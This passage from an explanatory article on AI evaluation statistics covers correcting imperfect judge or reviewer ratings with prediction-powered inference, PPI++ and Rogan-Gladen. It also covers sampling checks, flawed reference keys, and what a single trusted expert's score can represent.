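Angelopoulos and colleagues' name for the 25 points is the rectifier. By chance, the 200 checked answers were slightly better than the rest, and checking alone would have put accuracy at 53%. The reviewer's scores for the other 800 revealed this. In symbols, with f as 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one, and Y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the estimate is

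$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unchecked}}f-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}}(f-Y)$$

where N is the number of unchecked answers and n the number checked. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The method requires fresh checks for each new system, but not the values of a or b. The table shows the average result each approach would give for the second system, whose true accuracy is 50% in both columns. "Old" means checks of the first system's answers.

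| Method | 40% of errors get high scores | 60% of errors get high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high scores, uncorrected | 65% | 75% |
| Old calibration table | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference, old checks | 65% | 75% |
| Rogan-Gladen, old checks | 50% | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference, new checks | 50% | 50% |

Researchers built and tested these methods mainly for machine labels, though Rogan-Gladen was developed for medical tests. The algebra also works for a human reviewer, because it requires only a score for every response and a verified answer for some of them. But people's standards drift more than a fixed program's, and people are expensive. A model judge can rate 100,000 answers for little money, while a human reviewer may take as long to rate an answer as someone else would take to check it.

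### Which method is more precise?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller error in large samples if the judge is imperfect but better than chance and the checked items are a random sample of the set being measured. Rogan-Gladen has the larger error because it divides by a − b, which magnifies every random error when the judge barely distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs.

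Plain prediction-powered inference isn't always worthwhile either. *PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make its intervals wider than those from the checked items alone. The improved version adds a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{checked}}+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unchecked}}-\bar f_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves out the ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The analyst picks the λ that makes the interval narrowest. Chen and colleagues showed that for yes/no outcomes and two-way verdicts, no standard method does better in large samples.

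The formulas in these papers give the following 95% margins of error for the second system, with 200 of its own 1,000 answers checked.

| Method | 40% of errors get high scores | 60% of errors get high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.4 points | ±8.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points | ±6.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±13 points | ±21 points |

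This reviewer's 800 extra ratings are worth very little. Even PPI++ barely improves on ignoring them.

Chen and colleagues' example with real data is similar. They treated users' votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models as the truth and had two language models predict the votes, with a tenth of the votes as the checked sample. On average, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is wide enough to give almost no information. Chen and colleagues don't dwell on it, but the checked sample had only 41 to 49 votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide, so the model judges seem to have added nothing.

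Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's ratings can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller. An expert reviewer may well be more accurate than the model, but not all reviewers are experts.

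Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wide intervals because a team can reuse the judge's error rates on a new system, which helps when checking is slow. In their simulations, they kept the tested system at 50% accuracy and varied the accuracy of the checked set from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. But the method needs a good judge. If the judge is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers, their formula implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can do better than using the same number of checks directly on the new system. For a system that is 80% accurate, the judge must be right at least 89% of the time. None of the seven model judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies, was good enough, although one was on an easier test.

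Whether a human reviewer's ratings are worth collecting also depends on their cost. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a cheap rating is worth having alongside an expensive one. If rating an answer costs as much as checking it and the system is 50% accurate, the rule for the plain method requires the reviewer's high or low verdict to be wrong on fewer than 12.5% of answers. The reviewer in this example is wrong on at least 25%, so a team that wanted only an accuracy figure would do better to skip the ratings and check more answers. The calculation changes if the team already has ratings collected for another purpose.

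### Do error rates stay the same?

Fiedler (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026) tested what happens when an analyst measures a judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so the true accuracy was known. On the biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B beats Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points.

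| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate checks for each model | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The correction with shared rates made the error much worse, and its interval made the result look reliable. Separate checks got the direction right but still overstated the lead. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct biology answers from its incorrect ones, with an a − b of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

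Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each system, and the difference in a − b between the systems, before trusting a corrected comparison. These figures can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics, the difference in a − b was small enough to be chance and the two models were practically level, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

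*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more direct test. The analyst applies the old calibration to a small checked sample of the new system's responses and sees whether the average error differs from zero. In its main example, a deliberately unhelpful system failed the test because the old calibration overestimated its scores by 0.31. The same kind of check would catch the convincing errors described above, where the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 20 points too high. Since a small sample can miss a smaller change, passing the test doesn't prove that the error rates are the same.

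A human reviewer's error rates can also change over time even when the system stays the same, so the checked answers should come from the whole rating period, not just the first week.

### Which answers to check, and how many

The sample has to be random. Checking mostly low-scoring answers, as teams are often tempted to do, makes the system look worse than it is because those answers contain more mistakes. A team can check some answers at a higher rate if it sets each answer's chance of being checked in advance and corrects for the differences, as *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* explains. The first system has 800 high-scoring answers and 200 low-scoring ones. Suppose the team checks one in ten of the high-scoring answers and finds 72 of 80 correct, then checks half of the low-scoring ones and finds 40 of 100 correct. Adding these up gives 112 out of 180, or 62%. Counting each high-scoring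 answer ten times and each low-scoring one twice gives 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is the correct figure.

For the Rogan-Gladen correction, the number of incorrect answers in the sample matters as much as the total. The 40% in the example came from 40 incorrect answers, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 25% to 55%. As a result, the corrected accuracy of the second system is 50% plus or minus 17 points, even with 1,000 new ratings and stable error rates. A team can narrow the margin to about 13 points by having the reviewer rate 100 answers the team already knows are correct and 100 it knows are incorrect, provided it chooses them without looking at the reviewer's scores.

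Edwards and colleagues' medical example has the same weakness. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, so the corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and the true rate could have been anything from zero to almost 10%.

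Smaller samples can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to a film catalogue with a specificity estimated from only three checked examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction can't work at all for a judge that gives every response the same verdict, or for a reviewer who gives everything a 5. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula could have recovered them from its verdicts.

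Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 checks are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. This case is unusually easy because the corrected accuracy is 0% and the interval can't extend below that. For a system that is 50% accurate, the same formula gives about 640 checks.

The interval must allow for chance in both the ratings and the checked sample. Rogan and Gladen's original interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that works better in small samples. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on random redraws of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often scientific reviewers made similar comments, based on a model's verdicts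 on 65,704 pairs of comments. Each of the 10,000 repeats redrew whole papers instead of single pairs, because comments on the same paper are related. Each repeat also redrew the model's error rates, which came from 164 checked pairs. A team rating chatbot conversations should likewise redraw whole conversations.

### A bad key, or none

All these methods estimate how often responses match the key, so they reproduce its mistakes. If the key wrongly accepts a fifth of the second system's incorrect answers, a perfect correction will report 60% accuracy instead of 50%, and checking more responses against the same key will make the estimate more precise without removing the error. The people who make the key should also work without seeing the ratings. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for the human checkers displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges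 that this pulled their answers towards it.

An expert's opinion isn't a verified answer either. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to adjust model judges' scores for diagnoses to match an expert panel's scores. The average difference between the two sets of scores was then zero, which the method guarantees on the data it is fitted to. The adjusted scores therefore estimate the scores the panel would have given, not how often the diagnoses were right.

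If there is no key, the team can still try a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. Suppose 65% of a system's answers get high scores, and the team believes that its reviewer gives high scores to between 85% and 95% of correct answers and between 20% and 50% of incorrect ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives an accuracy between 33% and 69%. The ratings do rule out some combinations of error rates. For example, the reviewer can't be giving high scores to 70% of incorrect answers and a larger share of correct ones, because more than 65% of all answers would then get high scores.

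Ratings often can't support a range narrower than that, and the range depends entirely on the team's guesses. Epidemiologists also have models that compare several imperfect tests when no definitive one exists, but these need assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. The usual assumption is that errors are independent. Reviewers who all believe the same wrong tax deadline would violate it, and their agreement would raise the model's estimate of the probability that they were right. The team would probably learn more by verifying even 50 randomly chosen answers, which would give an accuracy figure to within about 14 percentage points.

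## What can one trusted reviewer's score represent?

Hiring several reviewers is expensive, and so is checking answers against the facts. Some organisations instead choose one person whose judgement they trust and use that person's scores to decide whether a chatbot is good enough. This can be a sensible way to run a project, but which conclusions the scores support depends on what the organisation takes them to mean.

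### The case for one expert

Hamel Husain, in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert can listen to colleagues but has the final say. The team then applies one standard and doesn't spend time settling disagreements over scores. Husain adds that if a team seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, its product may be too broad.

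Husain's 2024 guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, gives two more reasons. Experts often can't state all their expectations in advance, and they discover some of them by judging real outputs and explaining each verdict. An expert who has taken part from the start also feels some ownership of the product and is more likely to approve it. Husain counts this as an advantage, and it does help to get a product finished, but it also gives the sole judge a stake in the result.

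Husain accepts that large organisations, and those that work across several fields or cultures, may need several reviewers, though he thinks one expert is often enough even for them. Organisations that use several should measure how well the reviewers agree. He warns developers against acting as the reviewer themselves or choosing a boss because it is convenient. If a company has to rely on its leaders, it should regularly check their assumptions against feedback from users.

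This advice draws on useful experience with more than 30 companies, but it doesn't rest on a comparison of teams that had one reviewer with teams that had several. Most of the reasons given for it concern making decisions rather than measuring quality. With one reviewer, there are no conflicting scores only because nobody else has scored the outputs. Husain suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. That is reasonable for finding faults, but 30 examples are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely. If 24 of 30 replies pass, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

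Exam boards have long worked in a similar way. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, explains that the principal examiner has the last word on an exam paper mainly for practical reasons. Someone needs the authority to settle disputed marks, and the board needs some agreed marks before the other examiners start so that it can check their work.

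### Four readings of one score

If the lead midwife at a maternity service gives a chatbot's reply a 4 out of 5, the service could interpret that score in four ways.

| Reading | What the 4 means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own standard | The reply earns a 4 under rules that this midwife has the authority to set | A clear mandate, a written rubric, and hidden repeats to show that the midwife applies the rules steadily |
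| A draw from the pool | One qualified midwife gave the reply a 4, and others might not | Scores from several other midwives for some of the same replies |
| An estimate of a panel score | A panel of midwives would give the reply about a 4 on average | The same shared scores, used to estimate reliability and severity |
| A measurement of fact | The reply is correct, to the degree that a 4 implies | Checks against clinical guidance or another verified source |

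The readings differ in what would count as a mistake. If the midwife sets the standard, a colleague's 2 doesn't show that the midwife's 4 is wrong, though the midwife can still misapply the rules when tired. If the 4 is an estimate of a panel score, the colleague's 2 is evidence against it. If the 4 is a claim about the facts, neither the midwife's authority nor the colleague's opinion settles whether it is correct.

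*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, reviewers apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive annotation, reviewers give their own opinions, and their disagreement is part of the data researchers want. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate but want teams to choose one, because data collected without that choice neither show the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one standard.

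To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.) People disagreed as much when given the short definition as when asked for their opinions. So if an expert's standard exists only in their head, or in a sentence or two, the organisation doesn't yet have a standard that anyone else could apply. The team can test this by asking a colleague to score some replies using only the written rubric. If the colleague's scores closely matched the expert's, that would show that the rubric conveys the expert's view, although that view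 could still be poor.

One expert suits a prescriptive project well, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that a descriptive project needs dozens or even hundreds of reviewers to capture the spread of beliefs about a single item.

### Where the rubric stops

A single reviewer matters most where the rubric gives no answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, each out of 10 points. The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, but on the third, about company law, alpha was −0.34.

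The official marking rules didn't cover answers that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers between 6 and 8, while the third gave them 1 or 2. In the main marking, each examiner had worked alone, marking all 50 answers to one question, and one of the two generous examiners happened to have this question. The strict examiner would have given the same answers about five points fewer.

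Only three of the shared answers fell into this gap, so the study can't show how often such splits occur. Neither reading looks like a mistake, and the Bar Council could end the disagreement by writing a rule. Until it does, the mark for such an answer depends on which of the two readings the reviewer holds, however well qualified the reviewer is.

The choice of expert can also affect a study's conclusions. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two independent clinicians. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence that they were too lenient was weaker when the more lenient clinician was the reference. A team with only one of these clinicians could not have noticed that its finding depended on which one it chose.

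### How far off might one score be?

The standard error of measurement describes the uncertainty in a single score. It is the typical distance between that score and the response's panel value, meaning the average it would get from an unlimited number of comparable reviewers:

$$\text{SEM}=\text{SD}\times\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and one reviewer's reliability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.7 points. A reply with a panel value of 4 could therefore easily get a 3 or a 5 from one reviewer. The variances used earlier to plan a study (0.50 for responses, 0.10 for reviewers' severity and 0.40 for the residual) give these figures.

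The error is also lopsided for extreme scores. A reviewer gives 5s to excellent replies but also to some merely good ones that happen to suit the reviewer's taste, so a 5 is more likely to be too high than too low. The best estimate of the panel value is therefore closer to the average:

$$\text{expected panel value}=\text{mean}+\text{reliability}\times(\text{score}-\text{mean})$$

With a mean of 3.5 and a reliability of 0.5, a score of 5 suggests a panel value of 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 4.25. If quality and errors follow bell curves, this estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so the panel value probably lies between 3.3 and the top of the scale.

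| Reliability of one reviewer | Standard error of measurement | Expected panel value after a 5 | Expected panel value after a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 3.95 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 4.70 | 2.30 |

Benton describes the same effect in exam marking. Averages of several examiners' marks vary less than a single examiner's marks, because one examiner may think an essay is brilliant or worthless, but a second is unlikely to have the same extreme opinion.

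If the team knows how severe its reviewer is, it can improve the estimate. With the same variances, a 5 from a lenient reviewer who averages 4.0 gives an estimated panel value of about 4.1, while a 5 from a harsh reviewer who averages 3.0 on comparable replies gives about 4.6.

This adjustment doesn't apply when the reviewer sets the organisation's standard, because other people's opinions don't matter then. The reviewer's own inconsistency still matters, and hidden repeats can measure it. If the two sets of scores have a reliability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.45, which describes how much this reviewer's score might change on another day. The 0.45 shouldn't be used for the panel reading, because repeats don't capture differences between reviewers. The reliability needed for the panel reading can't be estimated from one reviewer's scores alone, and using a figure from another study is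 risky because reliability depends on how varied the responses are.

### One expert against a panel

Philipp and colleagues measured how well a single physician represents a group. A typical pair of their ten physicians gave the same verdict on 84% of the medical answers (kappa 0.61). Agreement between each physician and the majority of the other nine was higher, at 88% (kappa 0.71), because a majority's verdict is steadier than an individual's. A single physician still typically disagreed with the majority on about one answer in eight.

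The physicians could also decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. An expert working alone needs the same option and someone to pass those answers to. Otherwise, the scores will include guesses that can't be distinguished from real judgements.

An expert may represent a panel well on one criterion and badly on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They used 21 criteria from four sets of questions. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table gives four of the criteria.

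| What the experts judged about the supporter | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 2 and 3 | Experts 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Communicated an understanding of them | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Validated the other person's emotions | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Shifted the focus to themselves | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Any of the three experts could have stood in for the others in rating whether the supporter explored the person's feelings, probably because questions are easy to spot in a transcript. Expert 1 was the outlier on communicating understanding. Experts 1 and 2 were the pair that agreed most on shifting the focus. The experts had little or no training for the task, so practice together might have brought their ratings closer.

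The people who had asked for support also rated some of the replies. On six of nine criteria, their ratings agreed more with the crowd workers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowd workers were both rating generously, which could produce agreement without shared insight. Still, Husain's principal expert is someone with deep expertise or someone who represents the target users, and in this study those would have been very different people. A psychologist's score for a mental health chatbot can represent a professional standard without showing how the replies felt to the person who received them.

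Comparing an expert with a panel that includes the expert can make agreement look much better than it is. Kumar and colleagues, for example, compare expert 1 with the median of all three experts. Even if three reviewers' scores were unrelated, each reviewer would still correlate at 0.58 with the average of the three, because a third of that average is the reviewer's own score. Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving each physician out of the majority they were compared with.

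Correlations that involve panels of different sizes aren't directly comparable. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of the 16 experts correlated at 0.16 on average, while a model judge correlated at 0.72 with the mean of all 16. Part of this gap arises because a panel's mean is easier to match than one expert's scores. If any two experts correlate at 0.16, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, which is still much lower than the judge's correlation. For a team with one expert, the 0.34 is the more worrying figure, because any one of these experts' scores would have revealed very little about the panel's opinion.

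### How many ordinary reviewers is one expert worth?

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a measure called rater equivalence that makes such comparisons easier to understand. They designed it for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. A classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest group of people whose combined judgement predicts other people's labels better than the classifier does. Resnick and colleagues calculate the average score for groups of one, two, three and so on, plot these scores as a "power curve", and find where the classifier falls on it.

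The same method can show how many ordinary reviewers an expert is equivalent to. If any two ordinary reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50, the average of two reviewers' scores correlates at 0.58 with another reviewer's, the average of three at 0.61 and the average of five at 0.65. An expert whose scores correlate at 0.60 with ordinary reviewers' does better than a group of two but worse than a group of three, so the expert's rater equivalence is 3. The group needs a sensible way to combine its judgements, because a poor one makes the expert look better.

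Benton's analysis of English school exams estimated that a principal examiner's mark was worth between two and three ordinary examiners' marks. Exam boards monitor their examiners with seeded scripts, each of which has a "definitive" mark from the principal examiner, sometimes agreed with other senior examiners. Benton used 10,786 of these scripts, from 724 exam papers, to test which marks better predicted the same students' results in their other exams. The definitive mark clearly beat one ordinary examiner's mark and narrowly beat the average of two, but the average of three or more was better.

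| Subjects | Correlation of the definitive mark with other results | Correlation of the examiners' average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern foreign languages | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Others, such as humanities | 0.744 | 0.771 |

Pooling marks helped most where marking relies on professional judgement. The test isn't perfect, because ordinary examiners might respond more to signs of general ability, which would help their marks predict results in other subjects. Benton mentions this explanation but thinks it far-fetched. The gains are small, so a board that prefers one authority loses little accuracy. An AI team with a very good expert may also lose little by relying on that person's scores alone.

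The word "definitive" describes the mark's role in the system and doesn't guarantee that the mark is right. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used definitive marks to estimate the chance that a student in England receives the grade that senior examiners would have given. That chance ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one for English language and literature. In every qualification, the chance of receiving that grade or one next to it was above 0.95. Rhead and colleagues say that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, though the boards' systems don't record this, and that the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners choose another. The 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that 48% of grades were wrong.

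Benton recommends replacing the definitive mark in the rare cases where ordinary examiners consistently disagree with it, and notes that principal examiners can be unwilling to change their minds. An AI team could use a milder version of this rule. If several colleagues independently disagreed with the expert's score for a reply, the expert would reconsider the score and either change it or explain it in the rubric.

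### Comparing versions

One reviewer's scores are better for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for establishing how good either version is. A harsh reviewer marks both versions down, so the harshness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. This is why reviewer A's scores alone could show a trend in Zhang and Esposito's interview data that a change of reviewers had hidden in the raw average.

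*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) provides some evidence for keeping the same reviewer throughout. The study used 140 English essays, mostly by learners, that 80 trained raters had scored, and kept the 12 raters whose scores best fitted a Rasch model. The reference was a combined score from those 12, adjusted for rater severity. When one rater marked every essay for overall quality, the scores correlated with the reference at 0.788 on average, compared with 0.775 when a randomly chosen rater marked each essay.

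The single rater also did better on all ten separate criteria, by up to 0.05. These differences are small, and both figures are raised because every rater's scores helped to set the reference. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low, so the result supports using one rater to rank essays but not to decide whether they pass. The choice of the 12 raters mattered more. Alpha for overall quality was 0.58 among them and 0.30 among all 80, although all 80 had been trained. An organisation should therefore test its expert's consistency before relying on that expert's scores.

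How to interpret a comparison between two versions also depends on whose preference the organisation wants to measure. Suppose one reviewer scores 200 replies from each version, and the new version averages 4.1 against 3.8 for the old one. With the variances used earlier, the 95% confidence interval for this reviewer's preference runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the reviewer does prefer the new version. For the preference of reviewers in general, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, because this reviewer's tastes may differ from other people's. The scores can therefore justify a release if this reviewer sets the standard, but they don't establish whether other qualified people would see an improvement.

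A sole reviewer's comparison can fail in several ways:

- The versions differ in something about which the reviewer has unusual tastes, such as a chatty tone.
- The reviewer's standards changed between rounds, which hidden repeats would reveal.
- The reviewer knows which version is new and hopes that it is better.
- The reviewer already gives nearly every reply a 5, which leaves no room to record an improvement.
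- Developers used the reviewer's comments to make the new version. It will then improve on the faults this reviewer notices, while the faults the reviewer overlooks stay the same or get worse.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) studied a mild form of the last problem. They took outputs that several people had already rated, gave more weight to those that one reviewer had scored highly, and measured the change in the other reviewers' average score. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, weighting that raised the chosen reviewer's average by a little under half a standard deviation also raised the other reviewers' average by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

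Reliability alone predicted the size of the gain poorly. Forecasts based on it were off by 0.088 points on average, compared with 0.017 for Choi and colleagues' method, which measures how one reviewer's high scores correspond to other people's. Reliability doesn't capture whether anyone else values the qualities a reviewer consistently rewards. The tests covered only weak selection, and even keeping the better of two outputs is usually stronger than that. They don't show what happens when a team spends months tuning a chatbot to please one person.

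### When the score stands for a fact

Experts notice errors that other people miss, but a single expert misses some too. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

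| Judgement | Share of moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 74 to 82% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100% by definition |

The specialists rarely raised a false alarm, so most of their errors were missed cases. Their weighted kappas with the consensus were high, between 0.82 and 0.91, but one of them missed about a quarter of the cases. All three had helped to form the consensus, so a specialist from outside the group might have agreed with it less.

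Through discussion, the specialists found that some of them had been using a different rule for when swelling near the centre of the retina needed a referral, and they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. A majority vote would not have fixed either problem. Their consensus was still a judgement from photographs, and other kinds of scan might have contradicted it.

An improvement in Krause and colleagues' AI system was also harder to see with the weaker standard. They scored how well the system separated eyes with at least mild disease from healthy ones, with 1 being perfect. Sharper images raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 1% against the majority vote.

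Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a better measurement of fact. Resnick and colleagues prove that, when a true answer exists but nobody has it, no fixed panel size will always give a classifier the score it would get against the truth. They show that a single reviewer can even rank two classifiers correctly when a panel of three ranks them the wrong way round. They recommend scoring against individual reviewers and averaging the results when there is no objective answer, or when obvious mistakes matter more than borderline ones. That advice assumes reviewers are drawn at random from the relevant group, which isn't true of an expert whom the organisation picked for a particular outlook.

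### A model judge built on one reviewer

In Husain's guide, the team uses the expert's work to build a model judge. The expert passes or fails each output and explains why in a critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. The team puts some of these critiques into the judge's instructions as examples, compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and revises the instructions until the verdicts agree often enough.

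High agreement then shows that the judge imitates the expert well, including the expert's severity, private rules and blind spots. Agreement can reveal little about accuracy, as an example from Resnick and colleagues shows. Suppose people's labels are right for 90% of items, and a classifier matches the labels 90% of the time. The classifier could be right every time and differ from the labels only where they are wrong. It could also be right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and adds as many of its own. A team that tests its judge only against the expert can't tell these cases apart.

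A judge may be more consistent than the expert because it doesn't get tired, but it applies the standard the expert had when the team built it. If the expert later starts failing replies with dead links, the judge will keep passing them until someone updates its instructions. Husain's process includes going back to the expert after major changes or at regular intervals.

Some experts are also harder to imitate than others. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 language models the same materials as their three Thai examiners. On the answers the examiners disagreed about, 22 models scored in or near the generous range and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it did not match that examiner consistently. If the strict examiner had been the organisation's trusted expert, none of the models would have applied that expert's standard from the official rules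 alone. The models had no worked examples. Critiques like those in Husain's method might have taught them the stricter reading, but an explicit rule would be safer. Choosing the model that agreed best with all three examiners would have favoured the majority's reading.

A constant difference in severity is easier to deal with. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges' severity mattered when essay scores had to be right in absolute terms, but correcting for it did not reliably change which judges agreed best with human scores. A team could therefore choose a judge first and then correct its severity before applying a pass mark.

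Judges can also add biases that the expert doesn't have. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. A team should therefore avoid using a judge from the same family as its chatbot, even if the judge closely matches the expert on other material.

### What should accompany the score

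An organisation that publishes one reviewer's score should state what it intends the score to represent. It should also give the reviewer's role, explain why it chose that person, and disclose any stake in the result. Readers need the rubric as it stood at the time of scoring, how the team chose the responses, and the share of responses at each point on the scale. They also need to know whether the reviewer could tell which system wrote each response.

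The organisation should also report the hidden repeats, shared scores or factual checks needed to support its interpretation of the score. This evidence costs relatively little. One extra reviewer can reveal a disagreement but isn't enough to estimate how widely opinions vary, so a small company might hire several outside experts for a few hours each.

A made-up report on the childcare chatbot might state that the service's lead content designer, who sets its quality standard, gave 300 randomly chosen replies an average score of 4.2. The designer unknowingly scored 40 replies twice and gave 29 of them the same score both times, and the average fell by only 0.05 the second time. Four other designers averaged 3.9 on 60 of the replies, compared with the lead designer's 4.3 on the same 60. A separate check of 100 random replies against the official guidance found 84 correct, which puts accuracy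 between roughly 76% and 90%.

The service could fairly use the 4.2 to decide whether the chatbot meets the service's own standard. It should expect a typical panel of designers to score the chatbot about 0.4 points lower, although four people give only a rough idea of the gap. If a parent asks how often the chatbot is right, the service should base its answer on the 84 correct replies.
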